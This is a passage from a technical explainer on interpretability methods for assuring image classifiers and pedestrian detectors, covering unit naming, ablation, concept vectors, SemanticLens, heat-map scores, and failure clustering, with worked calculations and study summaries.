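3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, *M*.
4. For each concept, take the labelled region *L* and calculate the overlap, called intersection over union (IoU):

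IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The numerator is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept region, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The sums cover all images with labels of the relevant category.

Suppose the mask of the supposed leg unit has 100 pixels, the labelled legs have 300, and 40 pixels belong to both. The union is 100 + 300 − 40 = 360 pixels, so the IoU is 40/360 = 0.11. This is almost three times the threshold, so the algorithm labels the unit a leg detector. But 60% of the unit's active area is not on legs, and 87% of the leg area is outside the mask. Even an overlap of 16 pixels would pass, since 16/384 = 0.042.

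The threshold has to be low because a small mask cannot have a high IoU with a large region. Even if all 100 pixels were on legs, the IoU would be 100/300 = 0.33. If a mask covers 0.5% of the image area, its IoU cannot exceed 0.04 for any concept that covers 12.5% or more. A unit that activates only on road surface could therefore fail the test while a much less precise leg unit passes.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold does not alter how networks rank. That is enough for their purpose, which was to compare networks, but not for a traceability entry. An applicant should also report the two shares that IoU combines: the share of the mask that falls on legs (here 40%) and the share of the legs that falls inside the mask (here 13%).

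The algorithm can only name a unit with a concept from its list. For one unit in the fourth layer of AlexNet, it chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In the pedestrian detector, "crosswalk" would suggest a spurious cue, while "horizontal lines" might seem harmless. The engineer could find out which label fits by testing the unit on photographs of blinds and railings, which have horizontal lines but no crosswalk.

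### How many units get a name

Bau and colleagues checked the names the algorithm gave to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Each convolutional layer of this network has as many units as the corresponding layer of the pedestrian detector. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The third column gives the number of units for which they accepted a description written earlier by a person. The fourth gives the share of these units for which they also accepted the algorithm's name.

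| Layer | Units | Human description accepted | Algorithm's name accepted | Units with an accepted name (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% | 21 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% | 71 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% | 133 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% | 152 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% | 138 |
| All | 1,376 | 882 | – | 515 |

If the algorithm named every unit in the third column, people accepted the names of about 37% of the network's units. At that rate, 861 entries in the detector's traceability document would be missing or doubtful. A newer detector might do better, because deeper networks such as ResNet had units that detected a greater number of distinct concepts.

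Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right parts to name. They replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. For example, if one unit responds to legs (*L*) and another to wheels (*W*), the new pair could be (*L* + *W*)/√2 and (*L* − *W*)/√2. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network's outputs stay the same. After the mixing, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

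Naming single units is therefore not arbitrary, since they match concepts far better than random mixtures of units do. A later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), draws the same conclusion. The experiment also shows that good test results do not make a network easy to trace, because two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how many of their units can be named. Batch normalisation, a routine technique that rescales the activations in each layer to speed up training, significantly reduced the number of matched concepts.

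### Switching units off

A unit's match with a concept does not show that the network uses the unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by ablating units in a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Another neural network marked the concepts in the images, and each unit's mask covered its top 1% of activations. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts.

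A unit with a low overlap (IoU) can still be a useful detector. One aeroplane unit had an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

To measure a unit's importance, the team set its output to zero without retraining the network. They then tested how well the network distinguished one kind of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

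| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. About 4% of the layer's units therefore account for most of its contribution to any one class.

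The damage from removing these units is good evidence that the network needs them, but weaker evidence that their names are accurate. Removing the "snow" unit would do the same damage if the unit responded to any large white area. As with occlusion, removing parts one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, such as two leg units. An applicant can still learn something important from a simple ranking, such as whether a unit named "crosswalk" is among the 20 that matter most for "pedestrian".

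### Whether easily named units matter more

An applicant with limited time might explain the most selective units first and assume that they matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. For each unit, they took the average activation for its preferred class, μ₁, and the average over all other classes, μ₂:

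selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit with an average activation of 0.9 on pedestrians and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Selectivity is 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

They then switched off each unit and measured the drop in the network's overall performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this drop was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Early layers caused most of this effect. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, switching off selective units reduced performance no more than switching off others.

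The 2020 ablation study seems to contradict this, because Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched concepts best, but the two teams measured different things. Morcos and colleagues examined preferences for whole classes and say that their result may not hold for features such as snow. They also measured the damage from removing units over all classes together. The 20 ski-resort units look unimportant by that measure, because removing them lowered the overall score by only 0.7 points, even though the network almost lost its ability to recognize ski resorts. For the pedestrian detector, the applicant should therefore measure the damage separately for each group that the requirements mention, such as children or wheelchair users.

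The results of ablation also depend on the value to which the engineer sets the units. On CIFAR-10, holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so the applicant should record the value.

Traceability is easiest when each function has its own unit, but a network that concentrates its functions in a few units may be less reliable. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst.

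### Single points of failure

Concentration is also a concern in car safety, where engineers look for single parts whose failure could cause harm. Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, apply this idea to image networks with a method called Neurons' Criticality Analysis. For each test image, it switches off one unit at a time and gives the unit a score:

- If the correct class still wins, the score is the drop in its confidence. Drops below a chosen threshold count as 0.
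- If another class wins with a confidence *q* below 0.5, the score is 1/(1 − *q*).
- If another class wins with a confidence of 0.5 or more, the score is 2.

If removing a unit lowers the confidence for "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.6, the unit scores 0.3. If the network instead chooses "cyclist" with confidence 0.4, the unit scores 1/0.6 = 1.67. A score above 1 therefore means that removing the unit changed the decision.

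Diviš and Hrúz were interested in automated driving, but they tested the method on four general ImageNet classifiers, using 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, removing a single unit could change the classification, especially in early layers with few filters. VGG-16 and ResNet50V2 were much more stable. All the test images were initially classified with confidence above 0.8, so the results may overstate the networks' stability on difficult images, such as a pedestrian at dusk. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the score to object detectors in *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks* and again found that removing one neuron can significantly improve or worsen performance.

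An assessor can use the analysis to find which units need attention, but not to determine what they do. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter language model made it collapse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. This does not show that the three neurons contain the model's knowledge of language, since a computer also stops working without its power supply, which contains none of its programs.

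### Units with several meanings

Some units do not have one natural name. Bau and colleagues show a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. A broader description may cover both concepts, as "four-legged animals" does for horses and dogs. A unit that responds to unrelated things is polysemantic. Network Dissection can hide this because it keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit. A unit with an IoU of 0.11 for legs and 0.10 for lamp posts would appear in the document as a leg unit.

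One likely cause of polysemantic units is that a layer may have to represent more features than it has units, so the features share units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found more polysemantic units in narrow networks such as ResNet18, which fits this explanation.

A shared unit does not mean that the information is lost. Suppose three units respond to three things like this:

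| | Legs | Lamp posts | Wheels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No unit has a single meaning, but A + B − C gives 2 for legs and 0 for the other two. A weighted combination like this is called a direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats directions as units, and a traceability document could do the same.

### Finding a direction for a concept

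*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to use example images to find a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. To find the direction for stripes, an analyst runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector, which points towards the striped examples. The full method, TCAV, uses the gradient to check whether a small step in this direction would raise a class score. If a step towards stripes raises the pedestrian score, the applicant has reason to suspect that the network relies on a spurious cue.

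The second part of TCAV is essential because it measures whether the network uses information about the concept. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a linear classifier alone shows only that the layer contains this information.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adapted a similar method to object detectors for cars. A small linear model learns from a few labelled images to mark the pixels that belong to a concept, such as an eye. Its weights are the concept embedding. Engineers can then test the detector against common-sense rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the linear model finds an eye where the detector reports no obstacle, the detector may have missed a person. These checks don't require changing the detector, and in Schwalbe's experiments they could uncover a substantial number of errors while the system was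 running.

Schwalbe also used concept embeddings to check that a detector represents relevant concepts and is insensitive to irrelevant ones, such as a person's size. These checks answer specific questions precisely, but they cover little of the network. Each embedding has one weight per unit, so ten embeddings in the detector's fifth layer account for at most 10 of 256 independent directions, or 4%, and the unintended function an assessor is looking for could be in the other 96%.

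### Following a decision through the units

Concept relevance propagation connects named units to a single decision. Like LRP, it passes the class score back through the layers, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of one unit or group. The resulting heat map shows where in the image that unit's or group's contribution came from.

If the class score is 6 and a layer's units receive relevances of 3, 2 and 1, the map for the second unit accounts for a third of the score. The applicant can therefore state how much of a decision the named units explain. If those units receive 4.5 of the 6, a quarter of the score is unexplained. Units that count against the class receive negative relevance, which can cancel positive relevance, so the applicant should total the two separately. The figures also depend on the LRP rules, as in an ordinary LRP map.

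Sparse autoencoders look for directions without a list of concepts. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy a layer's activations **a** through a set of features **f**:

**f** = ReLU(*W***a** + **b**)  and  **â** = *V***f** + **c**

Training minimises ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the copy **â**, and the second penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. There are usually many more features than units. For the three units above, a successful autoencoder would have separate features for legs, lamp posts and wheels. Somebody still has to name each feature from the images that activate it, so all the earlier questions about names still apply.

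The engineer can measure how much the features account for by comparing the original activations with a copy reconstructed from the features. If the activations (1, 1, 0) are reconstructed as (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the squared error is 0.03 out of 2, so the copy is 98.5% accurate. The engineer can also run the rest of the network on the copy, which gives a figure much more useful to an assessor. If the detector then misses 10% of pedestrians instead of 5%, the 1.5% that the features left out included something important.

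An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network reached a decision. Its nodes are units or features, and its arrows show how strongly each node influences the next. Researchers who study language models often build these graphs from sparse features. Dreyer and colleagues built theirs for an image classifier from concept relevance scores. In the graph for the class "ox", a node for long fur depended on grass in the layer below, so the unit probably responds to long-furred animals on green grass.

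Gaps in the naming of nodes can add up across the layers of a graph. If named nodes hold 80% of the relevance in each of three layers, and all of it is positive, as little as 40% could pass through named nodes in all three. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the computations inside networks, concludes that many problems must be solved before the field can deliver many of its practical benefits.

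### SemanticLens and component-by-component checking

Dreyer and colleagues developed SemanticLens to help engineers understand the role of every component in a neural network, as they do in an aeroplane. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that led the work, calls it a step towards explaining and verifying networks component by component. SemanticLens names units automatically, so engineers can examine a whole layer instead of a selection of units.

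For each unit, the program collects the images that activate it most and uses concept relevance propagation to crop them to the relevant part. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images per unit were enough for a stable result. The program passes the crops to CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to pictures and text that match. The average list for the 30 crops represents the unit.

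An engineer can now type "zebra crossing" and search for matching units. The program compares the list for the text, **t**, with the list for each unit, **u**, by cosine similarity:

*s* = **t** · **u** / (‖**t**‖ ‖**u**‖)

The method subtracts a unit's similarity to an empty text from its similarity to each concept, which removes meaningless matches. A unit with a similarity of 0.27 to "zebra crossing" and 0.22 to the empty text scores 0.05 for that concept. If no concept on the engineer's list scores above zero, the unit gets no name.

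For an audit, the engineer writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. The program scores every unit against both lists and uses relevance to show how much each unit matters for the class. A person then examines the important units that match neither list, which can reveal functions nobody expected. TCAV has no equivalent of this step.

The audit of "ox" in a ResNet50 classifier found units for valid concepts such as curved horns, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The team then generated images with one or more of these last three but no ox. Images with only one of the three almost always got a lower ox score than images of real oxen. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the images.

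The extended audit covered 26 more classes. In every one, the network relied partly on spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These are only 26 of 1,000 classes in one network, and some background concepts may be harmless. Still, the audit was much broader than anyone could manage by looking at units one at a time.

The record of the ox audit also shows why traceability documents must be written carefully. In different places, the paper describes neuron 179 in layer 3 as responding to long fur and to an Indian person. This may be a numbering error, or the neuron may be polysemantic, and an assessor would have to ask which.

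SemanticLens can estimate how polysemantic a unit is. It divides the unit's crops into two groups, combines the CLIP lists within each group, and subtracts the similarity of the two results from 1. If one group shows legs, the other shows lamp posts, and the similarity is 0.3, the unit scores 0.7. By these measures, vision transformers had less clear units than ResNets. Training with a penalty on active units made units clearer and less polysemantic, so an applicant who needs traceability should consider the penalty before training the network.

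The names can be no more reliable than CLIP, itself a neural network that nobody has certified for this purpose. CLIP may also group things that the audited network distinguishes. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish, which have similar meanings but may have quite different functions in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. The program also names a unit from its strongest activations alone, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the nine strongest.

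The hardest test of the aeroplane comparison was a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The team used SemanticLens to find units that responded to rulers, coloured plasters and reddish skin, none of which should influence the diagnosis. They then removed 40 of the 512 units in the network's second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean photographs improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the spurious cues. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on photographs without melanoma by more than 20%.

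Removing the named units did not remove the function, probably because information about red skin was still reaching the decision through units with other names or no name. Retraining the network on photographs with artificial plasters, rulers and similar artefacts added at random greatly reduced the sensitivity. The names had, however, helped the team find the fault and the training images behind it.

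## Looking for wrong reasons in heat maps

An engineer looking through heat maps for a spurious cue, such as the zebra crossing, can compare each map with an outline of the person. This provides a measurement rather than just an impression that "the maps looked sensible".

### Scoring a map against an outline

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, define two scores of this kind. Some of them had also worked on the 2017 proposal for neuron-to-feature traceability. The scores need photographs in which somebody has marked the exact pixels of each object. For one pedestrian, the procedure is as follows:

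1. Run the detector on the photograph and check that it finds the pedestrian.
2. Make an occlusion map. At each position of the covering patch, record the probability of "pedestrian" that remains.
3. Choose a threshold ρ. A position is "hot" if the remaining probability is below ρ.
4. Mark every position at which the patch covers at least part of the person.
5. Count the positions and calculate:

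interpretation precision = hot positions that touch the person / all hot positions

occlusion sensitivity = hot positions that touch the person / all positions that touch the person

If the network also draws boxes around objects, step 2 uses the highest probability for the correct class among the boxes that overlap enough with the labelled one.

Cheng and colleagues show a map with nine "hot pixels". Five are on the person's head and four are off the body. Thirty of the map's pixels touch the body. The interpretation precision is therefore 5/9, or 0.56, and the occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, or 0.17.

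Low interpretation precision means that covering the surroundings often makes the detector lose the person. The engineer should then test whether the detector still finds people in other surroundings and, if it does not, add training photographs of people in such places. In a street scene, Cheng and colleagues found that the network identified a red car mostly from the correct areas, but the heat map for a person in front of the car had many hot positions elsewhere.

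Low occlusion sensitivity is better, because a high value means that a small obstacle could hide the person from the detector in many positions. At 0.17, a small obstacle would do no harm in most positions, but all five critical positions are on the head. If other photographs show the same pattern, the engineer should test the detector on people whose heads are behind a road sign, and may need to train the network on more images of partly hidden people.

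Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity have to be read together. A detector that loses the person wherever the patch touches the body, and nowhere else, has a perfect interpretation precision of 1 but also the worst possible occlusion sensitivity, which is 1 too. If no position is hot, the interpretation precision is 0/0 and therefore undefined. This can happen with a very robust detector, or with one that has two cues and needs only one of them.

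Cheng and colleagues leave the threshold ρ to the user and set no pass mark. If the detector gives an uncovered crop a probability of 0.58 and the engineer has set ρ to 0.6, almost every position counts as hot, including those where the patch changes nothing. The precision then only reflects how much of the map the person fills. The applicant should fix ρ in advance, repeat the count with a higher and a lower value, and report separately any crops whose probability is below ρ before the patch is applied.

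The patch size also affects the result, because a position counts as touching the person even if the patch covers only the edge of a shoe. With a patch 32 pixels wide, a detector that relies on the kerb beside the shoe can still score well. The score should also be compared with chance. If the map in the example had 100 positions, hot positions scattered at random would give a precision of about 0.30, so 0.56 would be better than chance but far from perfect.

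For a set of photographs, Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the average, minimum or maximum precision. An average can hide crops with low precision. If 90 crops have a precision of 0.9 and ten have 0.1, the average is still 0.82. An assessor would learn more from the whole distribution and from the ten maps with the lowest precision.

### When the surroundings are a fair cue

Some objects are easier to recognise with the help of their surroundings. A pedestrian 40 metres away may be only a few pixels wide, and the pavement helps to tell the person from a post. A wheel is good evidence of a cyclist, although it lies outside the outline of the cyclist's body. Low interpretation precision is therefore a fault only if the surroundings are an unreliable guide in the conditions for which the applicant wants approval.

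The engineer can test whether the detector depends on the pavement by comparing miss rates. If the detector misses 4% of people on pavements and 4% of equally distant people on an open road, it may use the pavement when there is one, but it does not depend on it. If it misses 15% on the open road, the pavement is a spurious cue for that part of the intended use, and a person who has just left a broken-down car is at risk.

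Before making the maps, the applicant should decide which surroundings are acceptable and write them into the claim. Otherwise it is too easy to justify whatever the maps highlight. The outline should follow the same decision, so if the class is "cyclist", it should include the bicycle.

### What the field trials used

The two scores became part of *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox for automated driving (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). Its diagram of a safety argument lists both as evidence for the goal of understanding the network's decisions. But the three worked examples demonstrate other functions: measuring how many kinds of driving scene the data cover, proving a property of a network that chooses which car to follow, and testing a traffic-sign classifier with noise and fog.

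The later field trials did not fill this gap. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) reports on two projects, one with a network that looked for signs of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina and one with a network that detected pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels.

| Tool in the kit | Retina photographs | Road tunnels |
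| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of scenarios by the data | Not used: few labels | Not used: conditions hardly vary |
| Formal proof | Not used: features poorly understood | Not used: features poorly understood, standard network |
| Patterns and coverage of active neurons | Used | Used |
| Loss of confidence under noise | Used | Used |
| Warning about unfamiliar inputs in operation | Used | Not used: human operators check |
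| Interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Sahu and colleagues credit the kit with making the networks more accurate and robust, but the heat-map scores did not contribute to that improvement. One reason for leaving the scores out of the retina project may be a lack of labels, since the scores require an outline of every lesion.

In the trials, scattered black and white dots reduced the network's confidence in its "healthy" verdicts by about 80% on average. The developers speculated that the network mistook the dots for small lesions. Heat maps could have shown whether they were right. If they were, covering a few of the dots should have restored some of the confidence.

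### Sorting thousands of maps

An outline score flags a map in which the network relied on the background, but somebody still has to find out what in the background it relied on. To find this out, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped similar maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

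Their best-known case also involves horses. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises statistics of small image patches, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. According to the LRP maps, the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner of certain photographs. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

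The team then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because they show how the tag affects the output, although the team used the maps to decide what to edit.

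Finding the tag this way required someone to look at individual maps. To cover a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make an LRP map for every photograph of the chosen class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which treats each map as a point in a network of links and gives similar maps stronger links.
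4. Use the eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from the links, to decide how many groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

A small example shows how step 4 works. Suppose there are four maps. Maps 1 and 2 are similar and have a link of strength 1, as do maps 3 and 4. Maps 2 and 3 have a weak link of 0.1. The calculation puts the total strength of each map's links on the diagonal of a matrix and the negative strength of each link elsewhere:

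| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Map 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Map 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In this simple version of the method, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The number of values before the large jump is the number of groups, here two. Without the weak link, the first two values would both be exactly 0.

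SpRAy found four groups for the older classifier's horse photographs. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The tag produced two groups, which points to a weakness. The method compares the maps position by position, so the same cue in a different place can look like a different strategy. It works well for cues that stay in one place, such as a tag in a corner or a crossing along the bottom edge of the crop. A logo that appears anywhere on people's clothing might not form a group.

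SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of other photographs. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The team had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. An assessor should therefore not accept a manual review of heat maps as proof that a network has no spurious cues.

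### Sorting the failures

A safety analyst is usually more interested in the photographs the network gets wrong. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, and a group of similar failures may reveal one. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed a method called HUDD for this purpose with IEE, a car sensor supplier (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, 2020).

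HUDD uses the relevance that LRP assigns to units inside the network instead of the map of the image. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each failure has a table of 169 positions by 256 units. The program scales these numbers and measures the distance between every two failures:

distance = √(sum of squared differences)

If each failure were described by only three numbers, (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) would be 0.14 apart, while (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) would be 1.27 apart. The program starts with each failure in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters, each time choosing the merger that keeps their contents most alike. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and identifies the common cause.

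Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. The fourth column of the table assumes that the engineer inspects five images per cluster.

| Network's task | Failures | Clusters | Share to inspect | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
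| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Points on the face | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

The team checked the quality of the clusters on the four networks whose test images came from a simulator, because the simulator's settings were known. If a cluster has a single cause, at least one setting should vary much less within it than among all failures. In the gaze and head-position networks, every cluster had a setting whose variance was at least 50% lower. So did 96% of clusters in the network that locates points on the face, and 57% in the network that detects whether eyes are open or closed. The test is lenient for the face network because a match on any of 54 coordinates counted and there were only about 22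 failures per cluster, so some matches could be due to chance.

In a stricter test, the team checked whether that setting was also close to a value they had judged risky in advance, such as a gaze near the border between two directions. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 15 of 17 head-position clusters and 8 of 14 eye clusters. (The gaze network had 16 clusters in the earlier count, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Some of the other clusters also made sense to a person. In two head-position clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which were not visible in any training image.

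The causes needed different repairs. One gaze cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output class. The engineers had to add that class, and more photographs would not have helped. A follow-up paper, *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), lists incomplete training data, incomplete class definitions and limits of the simulator as the kinds of problem found with HUDD.

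HUDD can also choose new training images by selecting those closest to the failure clusters. Retraining with them raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of this gain came from having more data. The baselines used the same labelling effort on randomly chosen images, and HUDD beat the better baseline by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. Even that comparison is biased towards HUDD, because it chose images that resembled failures in the test set, and the team then measured accuracy on the same test set. An applicant who uses the method would need a fresh set of photographs for the final evaluation.

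The same research group later examined whether heat maps are the best basis for sorting failures into clusters. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares 99 combinations of methods on six networks. The group added known faults to images, such as blur or a hand over the mouth, and measured each cluster's purity, the share of its images with the most common fault. If 18 of 20 images in a cluster are blurred, the purity is 90%.

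Combinations that described the images with an unmodified ImageNet classifier had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for those based on heat maps or autoencoders. On failures that the team had not added, one HUDD combination produced the purest clusters, at 92%, but found only 91% of the kinds of failure. The best combination overall, which used VGG-16, found all of them with a purity of 87%. For safety analysis, finding every kind of failure matters more than slightly purer clusters. None of the best combinations did well with faults that made up less than 5% of the failures, though such faults can still be deadly.

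These results suggest that an applicant should first sort failures by what the images look like, then use heat maps to investigate a cluster. Sorting by appearance is practical because it needs no access to the network's inner layers. However, it cannot replace SpRAy, because two photographs of horses can look alike while the network recognises one by the animal and the other by the tag.

### Repeating the check after every change

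Developers retrain a network many times, and each version may pick up a new cue. In ordinary software, a regression test repeats an earlier check to see whether a change has broken something. In *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021) propose using heat maps for automatic regression tests between training a network and releasing it.

Their trial network classified images from a camera in a Swedish underpass as showing a pedestrian, a dog walker, a cyclist or nobody. It was right for 80% of 110 daytime test images. In the Grad-CAM map for one cyclist, the front wheel was brightest, followed by the upper leg and saddle. Those are plausible features for recognising a cyclist, but the map also highlighted a far wall.

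A night-time image was more informative. The network classified a pedestrian as a cyclist with 93% confidence, and the map highlighted the whole kerb. Borg and colleagues checked the training images and found that several daytime pictures of cyclists had a dark puddle along the kerb. They think the network mistook night-time shadows for water. This is a good hypothesis, but they did not test it by painting out the shadow or adding a puddle to an image of a pedestrian. The image was also outside the network's specification, which covered only daytime images.

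The team also averaged the maps of the whole test set. The average was suspiciously bright in the top right corner and high on the left wall, but they searched the training images and found no explanation. Occasional cues are also hard to see in an average. If a tag appears in a fifth of the photographs and has a value of 1 in those maps and 0 in the rest, its average is only 0.2. Clustering would group the tagged photographs together.

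Borg and colleagues plan to have the software compare the highlighted pixels with labelled boxes, but they describe no results. For the pedestrian detector, such a test could calculate the share of each map's total that lies inside the person's outline. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, but the average share inside the outline falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The new version would pass the accuracy test, but the heat-map test would stop its release until an engineer had found out where the highlighting had moved.

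The test's limit has to allow for normal variation in the share, which the developers could measure by training the same design several times with different random starting weights. They should also keep the photographs, software and map settings fixed, so that a change in the share reflects a change in the network. An outline is better than a box, because a box around a standing person contains a lot of road. Priyadershi and colleagues found Grad-CAM admissible only for verification under their 2026 rubric, and a regression test is part of that stage.

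Developers outside the car industry have also built heat maps into automated pipelines. *Enhancing Cell Counting through MLOps* (2025) describes software that counts cells in images and produces a Grad-CAM map to explain the count. The paper compares maps from networks trained in two ways and concludes, from visual inspection of a few examples, that both capture the cells. Given outlines of the cells, the pipeline could score how well the maps match them and compare the scores from one version to the next.

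### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical images often contain marks that have nothing to do with the patient's body, and these can predict a diagnosis because hospitals treat different patients. For example, the skin-cancer network in the 2025 SemanticLens study responded to rulers and plasters. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner.

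They created similar faults on purpose to test explanation methods. In one experiment, a network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children before puberty. They used stripes and a blurred background in the same way, and also worked with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took images without it that the network did not assign to the linked class, added the cue, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class:

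spurious score = images that switch to the linked class / images tested

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and one below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. The researchers tested four kinds of heat map, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The maps could detect a visible tag or stripes if the researchers knew what to look for, but they worked less well for the blurred background. They could also wrongly suggest that a normal network relied on a cue. These results don't show whether people notice a cue that nobody has told them about.

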